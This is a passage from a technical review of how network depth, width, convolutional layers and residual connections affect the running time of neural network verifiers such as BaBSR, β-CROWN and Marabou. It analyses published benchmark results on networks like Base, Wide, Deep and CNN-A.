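Kaulen and colleagues' models don't take the number of layers or the total number of neurons as inputs. For α,β-CROWN, the most useful inputs overall were the number of subproblems and the current lower bound. On 5×100 and 8×100, the bounds computed before branching and the smallest lead found by an attack were especially important. Each combination of network and verifier had its own model, so depth and width never varied within a model and couldn't have improved its predictions. The study shows that bounds help explain why one image takes longer than another on the same network, but it doesn't test whether architecture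 helps once the bounds are known.

The number of unstable neurons, one of the inputs, also mattered little. This is surprising because, by the worst-case formula in *Clip-and-Verify* (2025), making ten neurons stable divides the number of subproblems by 1,024. Kaulen and colleagues suggest that the search tree's maximum size has little effect because 600 seconds is too short to explore the whole tree. This number could still be more useful for comparing different networks, where the number of unstable neurons probably varies more.

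Troxell and colleagues compared difficulty across many networks, but their Difficulty Profile doesn't include the number of layers. They don't claim the profile captures everything that determines running time, so depth could still add some information.

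## Three CIFAR-10 networks: base, wide and deep

Differences in radius obscured the effect of width in the digit classifiers. Three small CIFAR-10 image classifiers called Base, Wide and Deep look better suited to the comparison, because Wide and Deep have almost the same number of neurons. All three were trained for provable robustness in the same way. Lu and Kumar (2019) built them in *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* to test a new way of choosing which ReLU to split, and verifier developers still use them.

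### Two ways to double a network

Base has two convolutional layers, which apply small filters across the image, followed by a fully connected layer of 100 neurons. Wide has the same layers but twice as many filters. Deep has four convolutional layers with eight filters each. The table gives the number of neurons in each hidden layer, which follows from the filter sizes, and the number of connections between neurons. The connection counts leave out the output layer and ignore the edges of the image.

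| Network | Neurons per hidden layer | Total neurons | Connections | One linear program (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2,048, 1,024, 100 | 3,172 | about 332,000 | 1.1 |
| Wide | 4,096, 2,048, 100 | 6,244 | about 926,000 | 4.9 |
| Deep | 2,048, 2,048, 2,048, 512, 100 | 6,756 | about 510,000 | 9.6 |

Deep has only 8% more neurons than Wide, but they are spread over five hidden layers instead of three. Solving one linear program takes twice as long on Deep. The extra neurons are too few to explain this, and Deep has far fewer connections than Wide. A more likely cause is the longer chain of constraints, in which each layer's variables depend on those of the layer before. Deep may also have had more unstable neurons, each of which adds inequalities to the linear program.

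### Half the branches at twice the price

Each of Lu and Kumar's problems is to determine whether a randomly chosen wrong class can score higher than the correct class within the radius. Their baseline was BaBSR, which computes quick linear bounds for the hidden neurons and then solves a linear program to bound the output. It averaged 4,137 seconds and 843 branches on Wide, and 4,016 seconds and 417 branches on Deep.

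Dividing the total running time by the number of branches gives 4.9 seconds per branch on Wide and 9.6 on Deep, the same as the times Lu and Kumar give for one linear program. Either the linear programs took nearly all the running time, or Lu and Kumar calculated those times by the same division. Either way, each branch took about twice as long on Deep, but the search needed about half as many branches, so the total times differ by only 3%.

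Because of how Lu and Kumar chose the radii, we cannot conclude from this that wide and deep networks of about 6,000 neurons are equally hard to verify.

### Radii chosen by running time

Lu and Kumar wanted difficult radii, neither so small that a proof is quick nor so large that a counterexample is easy to find. They looked for a radius for each image by binary search, starting near the radius used in training and using BaBSR as the test. Such a search moves to a larger radius after a proof and to a smaller one after a counterexample or a timeout. They kept only radii at which the property was true or BaBSR timed out. With a limit of 7,200 seconds, this produced 300 properties for Wide and 250 for Deep, all of which BaBSR could solve.

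Such a search can hide a difference in running time between two networks. Suppose that every increase of 0.001 in the radius multiplies BaBSR's time by ten, and that one network takes ten times as long as another at any given radius. The search would choose radii about 0.001 smaller for the slower network, so the two average times would be nearly equal and the tenfold difference would show up only in the radii.

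Lu and Kumar's averages do follow the time limit. They repeated the experiment on MNIST digits with three smaller networks of the same layouts, and with shorter limits:

| Network | Limit in the radius search (s) | BaBSR's average time (s) | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Base | 3,600 | 1,589 | 44% |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 7,200 | 4,137 | 57% |
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 7,200 | 4,016 | 56% |
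| MNIST Base | 1,800 | 878 | 49% |
| MNIST Wide | 3,600 | 1,888 | 52% |
| MNIST Deep | 3,600 | 1,895 | 53% |

The first average combines three groups that Lu and Kumar report separately as easy, medium and hard. With half the time limit, the average times for Wide and Deep were also roughly half as long, even though the images and network sizes had changed too. The averages therefore reflect the time limit more than the networks.

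The branch counts are no better as a measure of difficulty. At 9.6 seconds per linear program, BaBSR can solve about 750 in 7,200 seconds on Deep, compared with about 1,470 on Wide. Lu and Kumar attribute the low branch counts on the larger networks to the slow linear programs. The search could therefore accept a property on Deep only if BaBSR needed few branches to prove it. On Base, the limit was about 3,300 branches, and it didn't apply to every property because Lu and Kumar kept some that BaBSR never solved (41% of the hard group).

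MIPplanet, a mixed-integer solver that was not used to choose the radii, timed out on 74% of the Wide properties and 61% of the Deep ones. The chosen properties were apparently somewhat easier on Deep, but Deep might not be easier at the same radius.

### The order on graphics cards

Linear programming solvers run on ordinary processors and handle one problem at a time. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2021) replaces them with a method that solves several hundred linear programs at once on a graphics card. Its verifier, BaDNB, also has a better rule for choosing splits, called filtered smart branching (FSB). FSB takes the few candidates that rank highest by BaBSR's estimates, computes actual bounds for each, and chooses the split that improves the bounds most.

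*Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) extends the bounding method that α,β-CROWN is named after. Linear bounds are quick to compute, but on their own they make little use of the information from a split. Suppose a split restricts a neuron's input z to z ≥ 0. For any β ≥ 0, f − βz is then no larger than f, so a lower bound on f − βz over the whole region is also a lower bound on f in this half. If f = z and z lies between −1 and 1, ignoring the split gives a bound of −1, while β = 1 gives the exact answer, 0.

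β-CROWN adjusts β and the slopes of its linear bounds in 20 small steps, for up to 1,024 subproblems at a time on these networks. With the best possible settings and the same intermediate bounds, it reaches the same lower bound as a linear program with triangle relaxations. Any difference in speed therefore comes mainly from how a verifier computes the bound, not from a different relaxation.

Wang and colleagues compared 12 solvers on 100 properties per network, with a limit of one hour. The table shows six of the solvers. GNN-online is Lu and Kumar's solver, which uses a small neural network to choose splits, and BDD+ is the bounding method that BaDNB developed from. The solvers in the first two rows use linear programs on CPUs, and the rest use GPUs. Times are averages in seconds, with the number of timeouts in parentheses.

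| Solver | Base | Wide | Deep | Branches, Base | Branches, Wide | Branches, Deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR | 2,368 (36) | 2,871 (49) | 2,751 (39) | 1,021 | 813 | 401 |
| GNN-online | 1,795 (33) | 1,367 (15) | 1,055 (4) | 565 | 373 | 132 |
| BDD+ with BaBSR's rule | 808 (20) | 506 (10) | 266 (4) | 195,480 | 74,203 | 12,723 |
| Fast-and-Complete | 695 (17) | 496 (9) | 106 (1) | 119,523 | 80,520 | 2,455 |
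| BaDNB | 309 (7) | 166 (4) | 10.5 (0) | 38,239 | 11,214 | 368 |
| β-CROWN with FSB | 118 (3) | 78 (2) | 5.7 (0) | 208,018 | 116,912 | 41 |

Most solvers that ran on graphics cards were fastest on Deep, often by a wide margin, though two with a tighter relaxation than the triangle were slightly slower on Deep than on Wide. Graphics cards widened a gap that already existed, since GNN-online, using ordinary linear programs, and MIPplanet were also fastest on Deep.

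The size of the gap is also misleading, because five timeouts among 300 properties account for almost all of it. β-CROWN's average is 14 times as high on Wide as on Deep, but if a timeout counts as 3,600 seconds, two timeouts contribute 72 of the 78 seconds on Wide, and three contribute 108 of the 118 seconds on Base. The properties that β-CROWN solved took about 10.5 seconds on average on Base, 6.4 on Wide and 5.7 on Deep.

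Deep's advantage doesn't come from cheaper branches either. With BDD+, a branch took about 4 milliseconds on Base, 7 on Wide and 21 on Deep, so Deep's were still the slowest. Deep simply needed far fewer of them. (The same division for β-CROWN gives 138 milliseconds on Deep, but with only 41 branches most of that must be the cost of getting started.)

The radius search probably explains much of this. Slow linear programs had limited Deep to properties with small search trees, and graphics cards then removed most of the time per branch while the trees stayed small. This fits the order of the networks, since Deep had the slowest linear programs and became the fastest to verify, while Base had the quickest and became the slowest. The cap on branches is not strict for other solvers, though. BaBSR updates its intermediate bounds after each split and β-CROWN mostly doesn't, so β-CROWN may need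 many more branches for the same property.

Better initial bounds also helped. With BaBSR's splitting rule, β-CROWN needed an average of 205 branches on Deep, compared with 12,723 for BDD+. Unlike BDD+, β-CROWN optimizes the intermediate bounds before the search begins. That should matter most in a network with many layers, where errors can build up more, but the two methods also differ in other ways.

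### New radii for the same networks

Two annual competitions reused the three networks with harder problems, under the name OVAL21. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021) describes ten images per network, a limit of 720 seconds, and properties that covered every wrong class. It again describes a separate radius for each image, found by binary search to make every property challenging. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) describes the same procedure, so these problems can't separate the effects of depth and width any better than the originals.

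The three networks remained difficult for longer. In *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024) reran β-CROWN on the 30 problems. It proved 20 of the properties, at most 29 of which could be true. Their own method, BICCOS, proved 26. When BICCOS shows that a combination of ReLU phases contains no counterexample, it turns the result into a constraint that can tighten bounds elsewhere in the search. These totals combine the three networks, so they don't show which was hardest.

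In 2026, Ren and colleagues tested their method for skipping subproblems on 100 verification problems per network. One variant reduced the average time by 17.9% on Base, 17.0% on Wide and 18.1% on Deep. Skipping subproblems apparently helps about equally on all three networks, but these percentages don't show which network took longest to verify.

Whether a property is true can affect running time more than the network's shape does. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that searches first where a counterexample seems most likely, which made verification up to 80 times faster on CIFAR-10. The method was particularly efficient on false properties, which Lu and Kumar had tried to exclude.

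### Passes back to the input

Within a single subproblem, depth adds the most running time through the computation of intermediate bounds. Wide and Deep each need more than 12,000 of these bounds, two per hidden neuron, and De Palma and colleagues note that computing them can easily become the bottleneck.

Computing linear bounds for hidden layer k takes k steps back to the input, one for each weight matrix. On Base and Wide, bounding the three hidden layers and then the output takes 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 steps. Deep has five hidden layers, so it takes 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 21. If the verifier keeps the intermediate bounds from the original problem, each subproblem needs only the final pass, which is 4 steps on Base and Wide and 6 on Deep. Deep then takes 1.5 times as many steps as Wide, instead of 2.1 times.

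Wang and colleagues found it too slow to recompute all the intermediate bounds in every subproblem, so after a split they updated only the split neuron's bounds. This makes the bounds looser but lets the search get through many more subproblems, and it helped overall on most of their networks. Reusing old bounds should do the most harm in deep networks, yet β-CROWN needed only 41 branches on Deep. Robust training and the selection of small search trees could both have hidden the harm.

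Extra width adds much less running time on a graphics card. Going from Base to Wide made a linear program 4.5 times slower, but raised the time per branch by only about 65% for BDD+ and 18% for β-CROWN. The card computes the additional neurons in parallel until it runs out of processing capacity or memory.

### Memory for slopes and coefficients

Memory limits how many subproblems a card can process together. The verifier in *Fast and Complete* (2020) handled 400 at a time on Base but only 200 on Wide and on Deep, roughly in line with their neuron counts. (The paper prints 3,756 neurons for Deep, but its layers add up to 6,756.)

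Part of the memory holds the adjustable slopes of the linear bounds. In principle, every bound could have its own slope for every earlier unstable neuron. Wang and colleagues estimated that this would take on the order of L²d² slopes for L layers of d neurons, and reduced the number to L²d by sharing slopes among all neurons in a layer. For a fixed number of neurons n = L·d, the shared total is n·L, so it doubles when the same neurons are arranged in twice as many layers. If every neuron were unstable, one shared set would contain about 16,500 slopes on Wide and 25,700 on Deep.

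Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, measured memory directly. While a method works back from the output to the input, it stores matrices of coefficients that express the bounds in terms of earlier layers. For a network of d layers of width h, Vorobyov and Ilyushin estimate the peak as

M ≈ (d + C)·h²,

where C is the number of coefficient matrices in memory at once. By this estimate, doubling the width quadruples the memory, while doubling the depth at most doubles it.

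Vorobyov and Ilyushin's formula underestimated the memory needed for the deeper network. Computing linear bounds without branching took 3,800 MB for four layers of 4,096 neurons. Doubling the width raised this to 14,759 MB, about as predicted, but doubling the depth raised it to 16,726 MB. The deeper network needed 13% more memory than the wider one, although it has half as many weights and roughly the same number of neurons. Vorobyov and Ilyushin attribute part of the excess over their formula to additional buffers that the software allocates when it sets up the network.

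During branch and bound, slopes take up almost all of the memory. On the MNISTFC network with six layers of 256 neurons, the weights occupy about 1.5 MB. Peak memory was 212 MB with 512 subproblems in a batch and 1,537 MB with 4,096, so each additional subproblem used about 0.37 MB.

### Splitting a network across two cards

A second graphics card is easier to use for a wide network than for a deep one. Vorobyov and Ilyushin decided against splitting a deep network by giving each card half the layers. Every bound has to pass back through all the layers, so the cards would have to keep sending each other full weight matrices.

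Instead, they first divided every layer between two cards. For a network with a single hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, this cut peak memory per card from 26.8 GB to 13.5 GB. With more layers, exact agreement with the original method would have required additional communication, so they used interval bounds for some of the hidden neurons. On the three MNISTFC networks, the largest change in a lower bound on the output was:

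| Hidden layers of 256 | Change in the bound |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.00000006 |
| 4 | 5.64 |
| 6 | 792 |

These measurements directly show interval errors growing with depth, on the same networks that have been hard to verify for years. The bounds remain valid, but a lower bound that is off by hundreds is unlikely to prove anything, and a search starting from it would need many more splits.

The second method stores half of each weight matrix on each card and assembles the full matrix only when a layer needs it. It produces the same bounds as a single card, and it reduced peak memory by 34% to 39% on networks with layers of at least 4,096 neurons. It saved no memory in branch and bound on the six-layer network, because each card still had to hold all the slopes.

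## Convolutional layers: many neurons, few connections

The Base, Wide and Deep networks consist mostly of convolutional layers, in which the number of neurons is a poor guide to the number of connections. A neuron in a fully connected layer takes a weighted sum of every value in the previous layer, but one in a convolutional layer reads only a small patch. The layer moves a filter, which is a small grid of weights, across the image and computes one neuron at each position. For a row of inputs u₀, u₁, … and a filter with k weights, neuron i has the input

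zᵢ = b + w₀uᵢ + w₁uᵢ₊₁ + ⋯ + wₖ₋₁uᵢ₊ₖ₋₁.

The weights and the constant b are the same for every i. A convolution is therefore an ordinary linear layer whose weight matrix is mostly zeros and repeats the same few numbers in every row. In *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks*, Ostrovsky, Barrett and Katz (2022) point out that verifiers typically convert convolutions to this general form, which makes them less compact. The repetition wouldn't shorten the search anyway, because two neurons with the same filter read different patches, so one can be active while the other is inactive.

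CNN-A, a digit classifier that Tjeng and colleagues verified, has two convolutional layers followed by a fully connected layer of 100 neurons. The first layer has 16 filters of 4×4 pixels that move two pixels at a time. It outputs 16 grids, called channels, and the second layer applies 32 filters of the same size and step to them. The counts below ignore the edges of the image.

| Layer of CNN-A | Neurons | Inputs per neuron | Distinct weights | Connections | Connections if fully connected |
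|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 3,136 | 16 | 256 | 50,176 | 2,458,624 |
| Second convolution | 1,568 | 256 | 8,192 | 401,408 | 4,917,248 |
| Fully connected | 100 | 1,568 | 156,800 | 156,800 | 156,800 |

With the same 4,804 neurons, a fully connected network would have 12 times as many connections.

### Fewer paths, shared pixels

Interval errors build up along fewer paths in a convolutional network than in a fully connected one. In CNN-A, at most 64 paths connect a pixel to a second-layer neuron (four positions in each of 16 channels), compared with 3,136 if both layers were fully connected. Applying the random-weight formula of Mao and colleagues to each pixel separately, without the ReLUs, gives an expected tightness of about 0.19 for the convolutions and 0.022 for the fully connected layers. The second layer's interval ranges are therefore about 5 times too wide with convolutions,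 compared with 45 times with fully connected layers. Adding channels reduces this advantage because each channel adds paths.

The errors that remain come from overlapping patches. For example, suppose a filter with weights 1 and −1 slides over three pixels, x₁, x₂ and x₃, each between −1 and 1. The two neurons compute z₁ = x₁ − x₂ and z₂ = x₂ − x₃, and both range from −2 to 2. If the next layer adds them, the result is x₁ − x₃, which also ranges from −2 to 2. Interval bounds give −4 to 4 because they ignore that raising x₂ lowers z₁ and raises z₂ by the same amount. If the filter moved two pixels at a time, the second neuron would compute x₃ − x₄, where x₄ is a fourth pixel. The two neurons would then share no pixels, and the range from −4 to 4 would be exact.

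In CNN-A, neighbouring patches share half their pixels, and the 16 neurons at any one position read exactly the same pixels.

### Ten times the neurons, a third of the time

Tjeng and colleagues timed their mixed-integer verifier on five networks that classify digits, at a radius of 0.1. CNN-B has four convolutional layers and two fully connected layers of 512 neurons. "Provable" training minimizes a guaranteed limit on the worst-case error. The other columns show averages per image. A search node is one subproblem.

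| Network | Training | ReLUs | Unstable | Classes ruled out by bounds | Search nodes | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-B | provable | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 | 8 | 46.3 |
| CNN-A | provable | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 | 2 | 3.5 |
| CNN-A | adversarial | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 | 750 | 135.7 |
| 2×200, fully connected | adversarial | 400 | 55 | 4.8 | 87 | 3.7 |
| 1×500, fully connected | provable | 500 | 298 | 0.0 | 4,641 | 312.4 |

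The largest network took a third as long as the adversarially trained CNN-A and a seventh as long as a network with 500 neurons. (On colour photographs, a residual network with 107,496 ReLUs averaged only 15 seconds.)

The number of unstable neurons predicts these times better than the total number does, but it also fails for one pair of networks. CNN-B and the 1×500 network each have about 300 unstable neurons, yet the solver explored 8 nodes on CNN-B and 4,641 on the 1×500 network. Tjeng and colleagues found that time also depends on how many classes the verifier can rule out before searching. It can rule out a class whose highest possible score is below another class's lowest. It could rule out nearly seven of the ten classes on CNN-B and none on the 1×500 network. This pair also goes against the rule about depth, since CNN-B has six hidden layers and the 1×500 network has one, but their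 training methods differed.

Size still affects verification time when the training method is the same. CNN-B has ten times as many neurons as the provably trained CNN-A, and at radius 0.1 it took 46 seconds, 13 times as long. The solver needed no branching for at least 95% of the images on either network at that radius, so most of CNN-B's time must have gone into computing bounds. With versions trained for a radius of 0.3, CNN-B took 98.8 seconds and CNN-A took 5.1, so CNN-B took 19 times as long.

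Much of that work takes little time in a convolutional network because many of the neurons are in the first layer, where interval bounds are exact and the verifier never solves a linear program. The first layer has 3,136 of the 4,804 neurons in CNN-A and, judging by the filter counts, 25,088 of the 48,064 in CNN-B. In later layers, the verifier starts with interval bounds and uses linear programming only if the range still includes zero. Without this shortcut, computing the bounds for CNN-A took 7.7 seconds instead of 3.4.

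A minority of images account for most of the adversarially trained CNN-A's average running time. More than half needed no branching, but 3% reached the twenty-minute limit, which alone adds 36 seconds to the average. The network wasn't obviously less robust than its provably trained counterpart. At least 4.2% of test images had a counterexample, compared with exactly 4.4% for the provably trained network, and the adversarially trained one made half as many errors on unaltered images.

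These times are from the late 2010s. Zhou and colleagues tested a similar small, adversarially trained digit classifier at a radius of 0.3, three times the earlier radius. At most 76.5% of the images could be proved robust. β-CROWN proved 71.0% and BICCOS 75.5%, so BICCOS left about 1% undecided.

The colour version of CNN-A has the same layer sizes as Lu and Kumar's Wide network. Tjeng and colleagues verified it at its training radius, 2/255, in an average of 22 seconds per image and left 0.36% of images undecided. BaBSR took more than an hour on average to verify Wide at the radii Lu and Kumar chose.

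### Removing connections and keeping the neurons

CNN-A differs from a fully connected network in much more than the number of connections. Tjeng and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the number of connections by setting the smallest weights in the slow 1×500 network to zero. They enlarged the remaining weights to keep the sum of absolute weights in each layer the same. In the last three rows, they also removed a quarter of the output layer's weights.

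| First-layer weights removed | Test error (%) | Timeouts (%) | Mean time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4.18 | 16.5 | 312.4 |
| 50% | 4.22 | 10.7 | 196.0 |
| 80% | 4.22 | 3.2 | 69.7 |
| 90% | 4.93 | 0.8 | 22.2 |

All four networks have 500 neurons, but the sparsest was 14 times faster to verify. Narrower ranges in the first layer probably don't explain the speedup, because a neuron's interval range is proportional to the sum of its absolute weights, and the rescaling kept the total of those sums constant. Tjeng and colleagues had expected sparsity to shrink the optimization problem and reduce numerical difficulties from tiny weights. The neurons also share fewer pixels, so a relaxation that treats them separately may lose less precision. The sparser networks compute slightly different functions, however, and the share of images with a known counterexample rose from 14.4% to 18.0%.

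The one experiment that compared layer types directly is weaker evidence about sparse connections. In a trial for GDVB, Xu and colleagues built two two-layer networks with the same number of neurons, one with a fully connected layer and the other with a convolutional layer. They trained each ten times and checked ten robustness properties. They conclude only that the number of properties solved "can vary with layer type". The verifier was ERAN with DeepPoly, which is inexact, so the trial measured whether its linear bounds were tight enough for a proof, not how long an exact verifier would take.

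### Splits that change very little

Sparse connections also affect which splits are useful. Bunel and colleagues found that splitting a neuron in the sparsest layer often barely raises the lower bound on the output. BaBSR therefore skips the undecided neurons of a large convolutional layer with small filters until its estimates for all other neurons are relatively small. Bunel and colleagues consider the estimates unreliable at that point and suggest choosing a neuron at random, with a preference for the less sparse layers.

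They give no reason for this, but the small number of connections may explain it. A first-layer neuron in CNN-A feeds at most 128 of the 1,568 neurons in the second layer, whereas in a fully connected network it would feed all of them. Fixing its phase removes the error of one triangle from only a small part of the next layer, and the first layer contains thousands of such neurons. A search that started there could therefore split many times before the bound changed noticeably.

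BaBSR also computes its estimates as if fixing one neuron left the ranges of its neighbours unchanged, a weakness that could matter when patches overlap. Bunel and colleagues tested this assumption on TwinStream, a set of 81 problems on small artificial networks whose neurons within a layer are highly correlated. BaBSR was among the weakest of the methods that split ReLUs, and a mixed-integer solver was the best overall. A variant of BaBSR that tightens the bounds of one layer with linear programs did better than the original.

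Overlapping patches probably create much weaker correlations than TwinStream does, since BaBSR did well on real convolutional networks. On a network with the same layers as CNN-A, it outperformed the mixed-integer solver at every difficulty level. On a smaller version with 1,226 ReLUs, it did better than the solver on easy properties but slightly worse on the hardest. Bunel and colleagues suspect that BaBSR's estimates become unreliable after many splits. On the larger network, linear programs are so slow that the search rarely makes that many splits within an hour.

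### Cutting away everything behind a neuron

CNN-Abs, the method of Ostrovsky and colleagues, uses the small patches to shrink the network before an exact verifier searches it. It computes bounds for all the neurons of one late convolutional or pooling layer, cuts their incoming connections, and treats these neurons as inputs that can take any value within their bounds. Earlier neurons no longer influence the output, so CNN-Abs deletes them. The smaller network is a relaxation of the original, so a proof for it also holds for the original. If the verifier finds a counterexample instead, CNN-Abs tests it on the original network. If the counterexample is false, CNN-Abs restores some of the removed neurons and tries again.

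Restoring a neuron also requires restoring the earlier neurons it depends on, and convolution reduces their number. In the smallest of the three test networks, restoring one neuron of the cut layer brings back only 36 of the 676 neurons in the first convolutional layer. In a fully connected network, it would bring back every neuron in every earlier layer.

Ostrovsky and colleagues compared Marabou with and without CNN-Abs on 100 digit images per network and radius, with a limit of one hour. Each cell of the table shows the number solved by Marabou alone, then with CNN-Abs. (Their own neuron totals are higher because they include pixels and count each ReLU's input and output separately.)

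| Network | ReLUs | Convolutional layers | Radius 0.01 | Radius 0.02 | Radius 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 860 | 2 | 100 → 100 | 87 → 94 | 71 → 87 |
| B | 1,680 | 2 | 96 → 97 | 51 → 67 | 9 → 22 |
| C | 1,712 | 3 | 76 → 79 | 15 → 22 | 1 → 5 |

CNN-Abs solved 573 of the 900 problems, while the other version solved 506. On problems that both versions solved, CNN-Abs took 84.3% as long on average, with a median of 75.4%. Nearly all the benefit was on true properties. CNN-Abs proved 526 of these, 496 of them without restoring any neurons. When a counterexample existed, it usually had to restore the whole network before answering. Only 22 of its 573 answers came from a partly restored network, so the gradual restoration that convolution makes possible rarely settled a problem.

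Networks B and C also differ in depth, though Ostrovsky and colleagues don't discuss this comparison. C has an extra convolutional layer but only 32 more ReLUs, and Marabou alone solved 92 of its 300 problems, compared with 156 for B. This fits the rule about depth for networks with nearly the same number of neurons. However, C classified only 86.6% of test images correctly, compared with 96.2% for B, so smaller changes to the input may have been enough to change its classifications. C also has an extra pooling layer, and the comparison uses only one trained copy of each network.

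### Wider seven-layer networks in 2026

CNN7, the seven-layer network that Mao and colleagues widened, is also the basis of a benchmark in the 2026 competition. To prepare it, its proposer ran α,β-CROWN on a standard and a wide version with a limit of 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images. Ladner and colleagues report these results:

| Dataset and radius | Certified accuracy, standard (%) | Certified accuracy, wide (%) | Timeouts, standard (%) | Timeouts, wide (%) |
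|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 66.04 | 60.28 | 6.58 | 14.33 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.49 | 34.60 | 1.34 | 1.32 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 27.81 | 28.35 | 2.36 | 4.01 |

Both networks in a row have the same radius and number of layers, so this is a fairer test of added width than most of the older ones. Timeouts more than doubled in the first row and rose by 70% in the third, but didn't change in the second. Training for the larger radius of 8/255 may have left fewer unstable neurons in both versions. The table has no average times and no deeper network, so it can't show whether extra layers would have slowed verification more than extra width.

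Certified accuracy in the first row was almost six points lower for the wider network, whereas Mao and colleagues found that width usually raised it. The timeouts could account for the whole drop, because if every undecided image were robust, the wide network would reach 74.6% and the standard one 72.6%. The extra width is of little use to a designer until a verifier can finish those 1,433 images, which took about 400 hours of computing and remained undecided.

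Another 2026 benchmark uses VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Its properties allow changes to anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. A single pixel affects only the neurons whose patches contain it. With VGG-16's 3×3 filters, that is nine positions in each of 64 channels, or 576 of the 3.2 million neurons in the first layer. The layer's other neurons stay constant and need no relaxation, although the affected area grows with each later convolution.

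## Residual connections and batch normalization

The network with 107,496 ReLUs that Tjeng and colleagues verified in about 15 seconds per image was a residual network. Such networks consist of blocks that add their input to their own result:

y = x + f(x).

Here f, the branch, is a short stack of layers, usually convolutions and ReLUs. A skip connection carries x around the branch unchanged, which makes deep networks easier to train because each block only has to learn a correction to its input. Many residual networks also use batch normalization, which rescales the inputs of neurons during training. Neither technique adds a ReLU, so neither gives a verifier a new case to split on. Skip connections still affect running time by changing the bounds a verifier computes, and batch normalization does so by changing the trained weights.

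### The same input twice

Take a block with one input between −1 and 1 and one ReLU:

y = x + max(−x, 0).

When x is negative, the two terms cancel, and when x is positive, the ReLU outputs zero. The block therefore computes max(x, 0), and its true range is [0, 1].

Interval arithmetic bounds the first term by [−1, 1] and the second by [0, 1], then adds these to get [−1, 2], which is three times as wide as the true range. The sum cannot reach −1, because x would have to be −1 in the first term and at least 0 in the second.

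Treating x and f(x) as independent is especially unrealistic, since the block computes one from the other.

Linear bounds keep x as a variable. For any slope λ between 0 and 1, the ReLU's output is at least −λx, which gives

y ≥ x − λx = (1 − λ)x ≥ −(1 − λ).

The verifier adds the two coefficients of x before it uses the range of x, so they can cancel. With λ = 0 the lower limit is −1, no better than interval bounds, but with λ = 1 it is 0, which is exact. α-CROWN adjusts its slopes and would find λ = 1, but a method that sets slopes by a fixed rule might not. For the upper limit, the triangle relaxation gives max(−x, 0) ≤ (1 − x)/2, so y ≤ (1 + x)/2 ≤ 1.

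Skip connections therefore loosen the bounds more in methods that ignore how values depend on each other than in methods that track these dependencies. The difference grows when blocks are stacked. With ten copies of this block in a row, the true output range is still [0, 1], but interval bounds give [−1, 11] and make all ten ReLUs appear unstable. Linear bounds show that y is never negative after the first block, so the verifier can classify the other nine ReLUs as inactive.

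### When a skip connection protects the bounds

The block above is a bad case for interval bounds, because the branch cancels part of its input and has no looseness of its own. A branch with loose bounds can behave quite differently. Recall the two paths that multiply an input by 3 and by −2, so that interval bounds are five times too wide. Now let a branch scale the sum of these paths by s and add a skip connection. The block multiplies its input by 1 + s, and interval bounds multiply the radius by 1 + 5s:

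tightness = (1 + s)/(1 + 5s).

The tightness would be 1/5 for every s without the skip connection, but with it the tightness is 1/3 at s = 1 and 0.73 at s = 0.1. Over ten layers, the plain version has a tightness of about 10⁻⁷, while ten residual blocks with s = 0.1 have about 0.045. Tightness still falls exponentially with depth in the residual network, but much more slowly.

The skip connection carries most of the signal here and adds no error, so the branch's error is smaller relative to the whole output. In a plain network, multiplying a weight matrix by a constant leaves tightness unchanged, but in a residual network, smaller weights in the branches make interval bounds tighter. The sign also matters. At s = −1, the branch cancels its input and y is always zero, yet interval bounds make the output range six times as wide as the input range.

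Training determines which of these cases a real network resembles, so one can't tell from the architecture alone whether its skip connections tighten or loosen interval bounds.

### One equation, no new choices

A mixed-integer program represents a skip connection exactly. Tjeng and colleagues note that the connection is linear, so the encoding needs only the equation y = x + h, where h is the output of the branch. In the one-ReLU example, the big-M encoding has the constraint h ≥ −x, which gives y ≥ 0. The solver gets this bound from the first linear program, without fixing the ReLU's phase.

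Skip connections can also encode part of the specification. LinearizeNN, a benchmark in the 2025 and 2026 competitions, tests whether the output of an aircraft-taxiing controller stays close to a linear function of its four inputs. Ladner and colleagues explain that the older specification format could not compare outputs with inputs directly, so the proposers added a skip connection that carries the inputs to the end of the network, followed by a linear layer that calculates the difference. A verifier then has to bound the difference between two functions of the same input, and interval bounds would ignore that shared dependence.

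### Few unstable neurons, few correct answers

The residual network that Tjeng and colleagues verified has nine convolutional layers in four blocks, followed by fully connected layers of 4,096 and 1,000 neurons. It was trained so that its robustness could be proved. The table compares it with the colour version of CNN-A, which had the same kind of training but with a smaller radius. Both networks classify CIFAR-10 photographs.

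| | CNN-A | Residual network |
|---|---|---|
| Radius | 2/255 | 8/255 |
| ReLUs | 6,244 | 107,496 |
| Unstable ReLUs, mean | 371 (5.9%) | 1,906 (1.8%) |
| Search nodes, mean | 196 | 41 |
| Time per image, mean (s) | 22.4 | 15.2 |
| Undecided images (%) | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Test error (%) | 39.1 | 72.9 |

The residual network has five times as many unstable neurons as the other network, but its search was shorter on average. For 95% of the images, the solver explored at most three nodes, and about 1% needed more than 1,300. Before searching, the solver could rule out about seven of the ten classes on both networks.

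The last row makes the result less impressive. The residual network misclassifies almost three quarters of the test images, and a misclassified image is already a counterexample without any alteration. The average apparently includes these images. If they took no time, the correctly classified images averaged about 56 seconds on the residual network and 37 on CNN-A, which reverses the order. The share of correctly classified images left undecided would also be higher on the residual network, at 1.1% compared with 0.6%.

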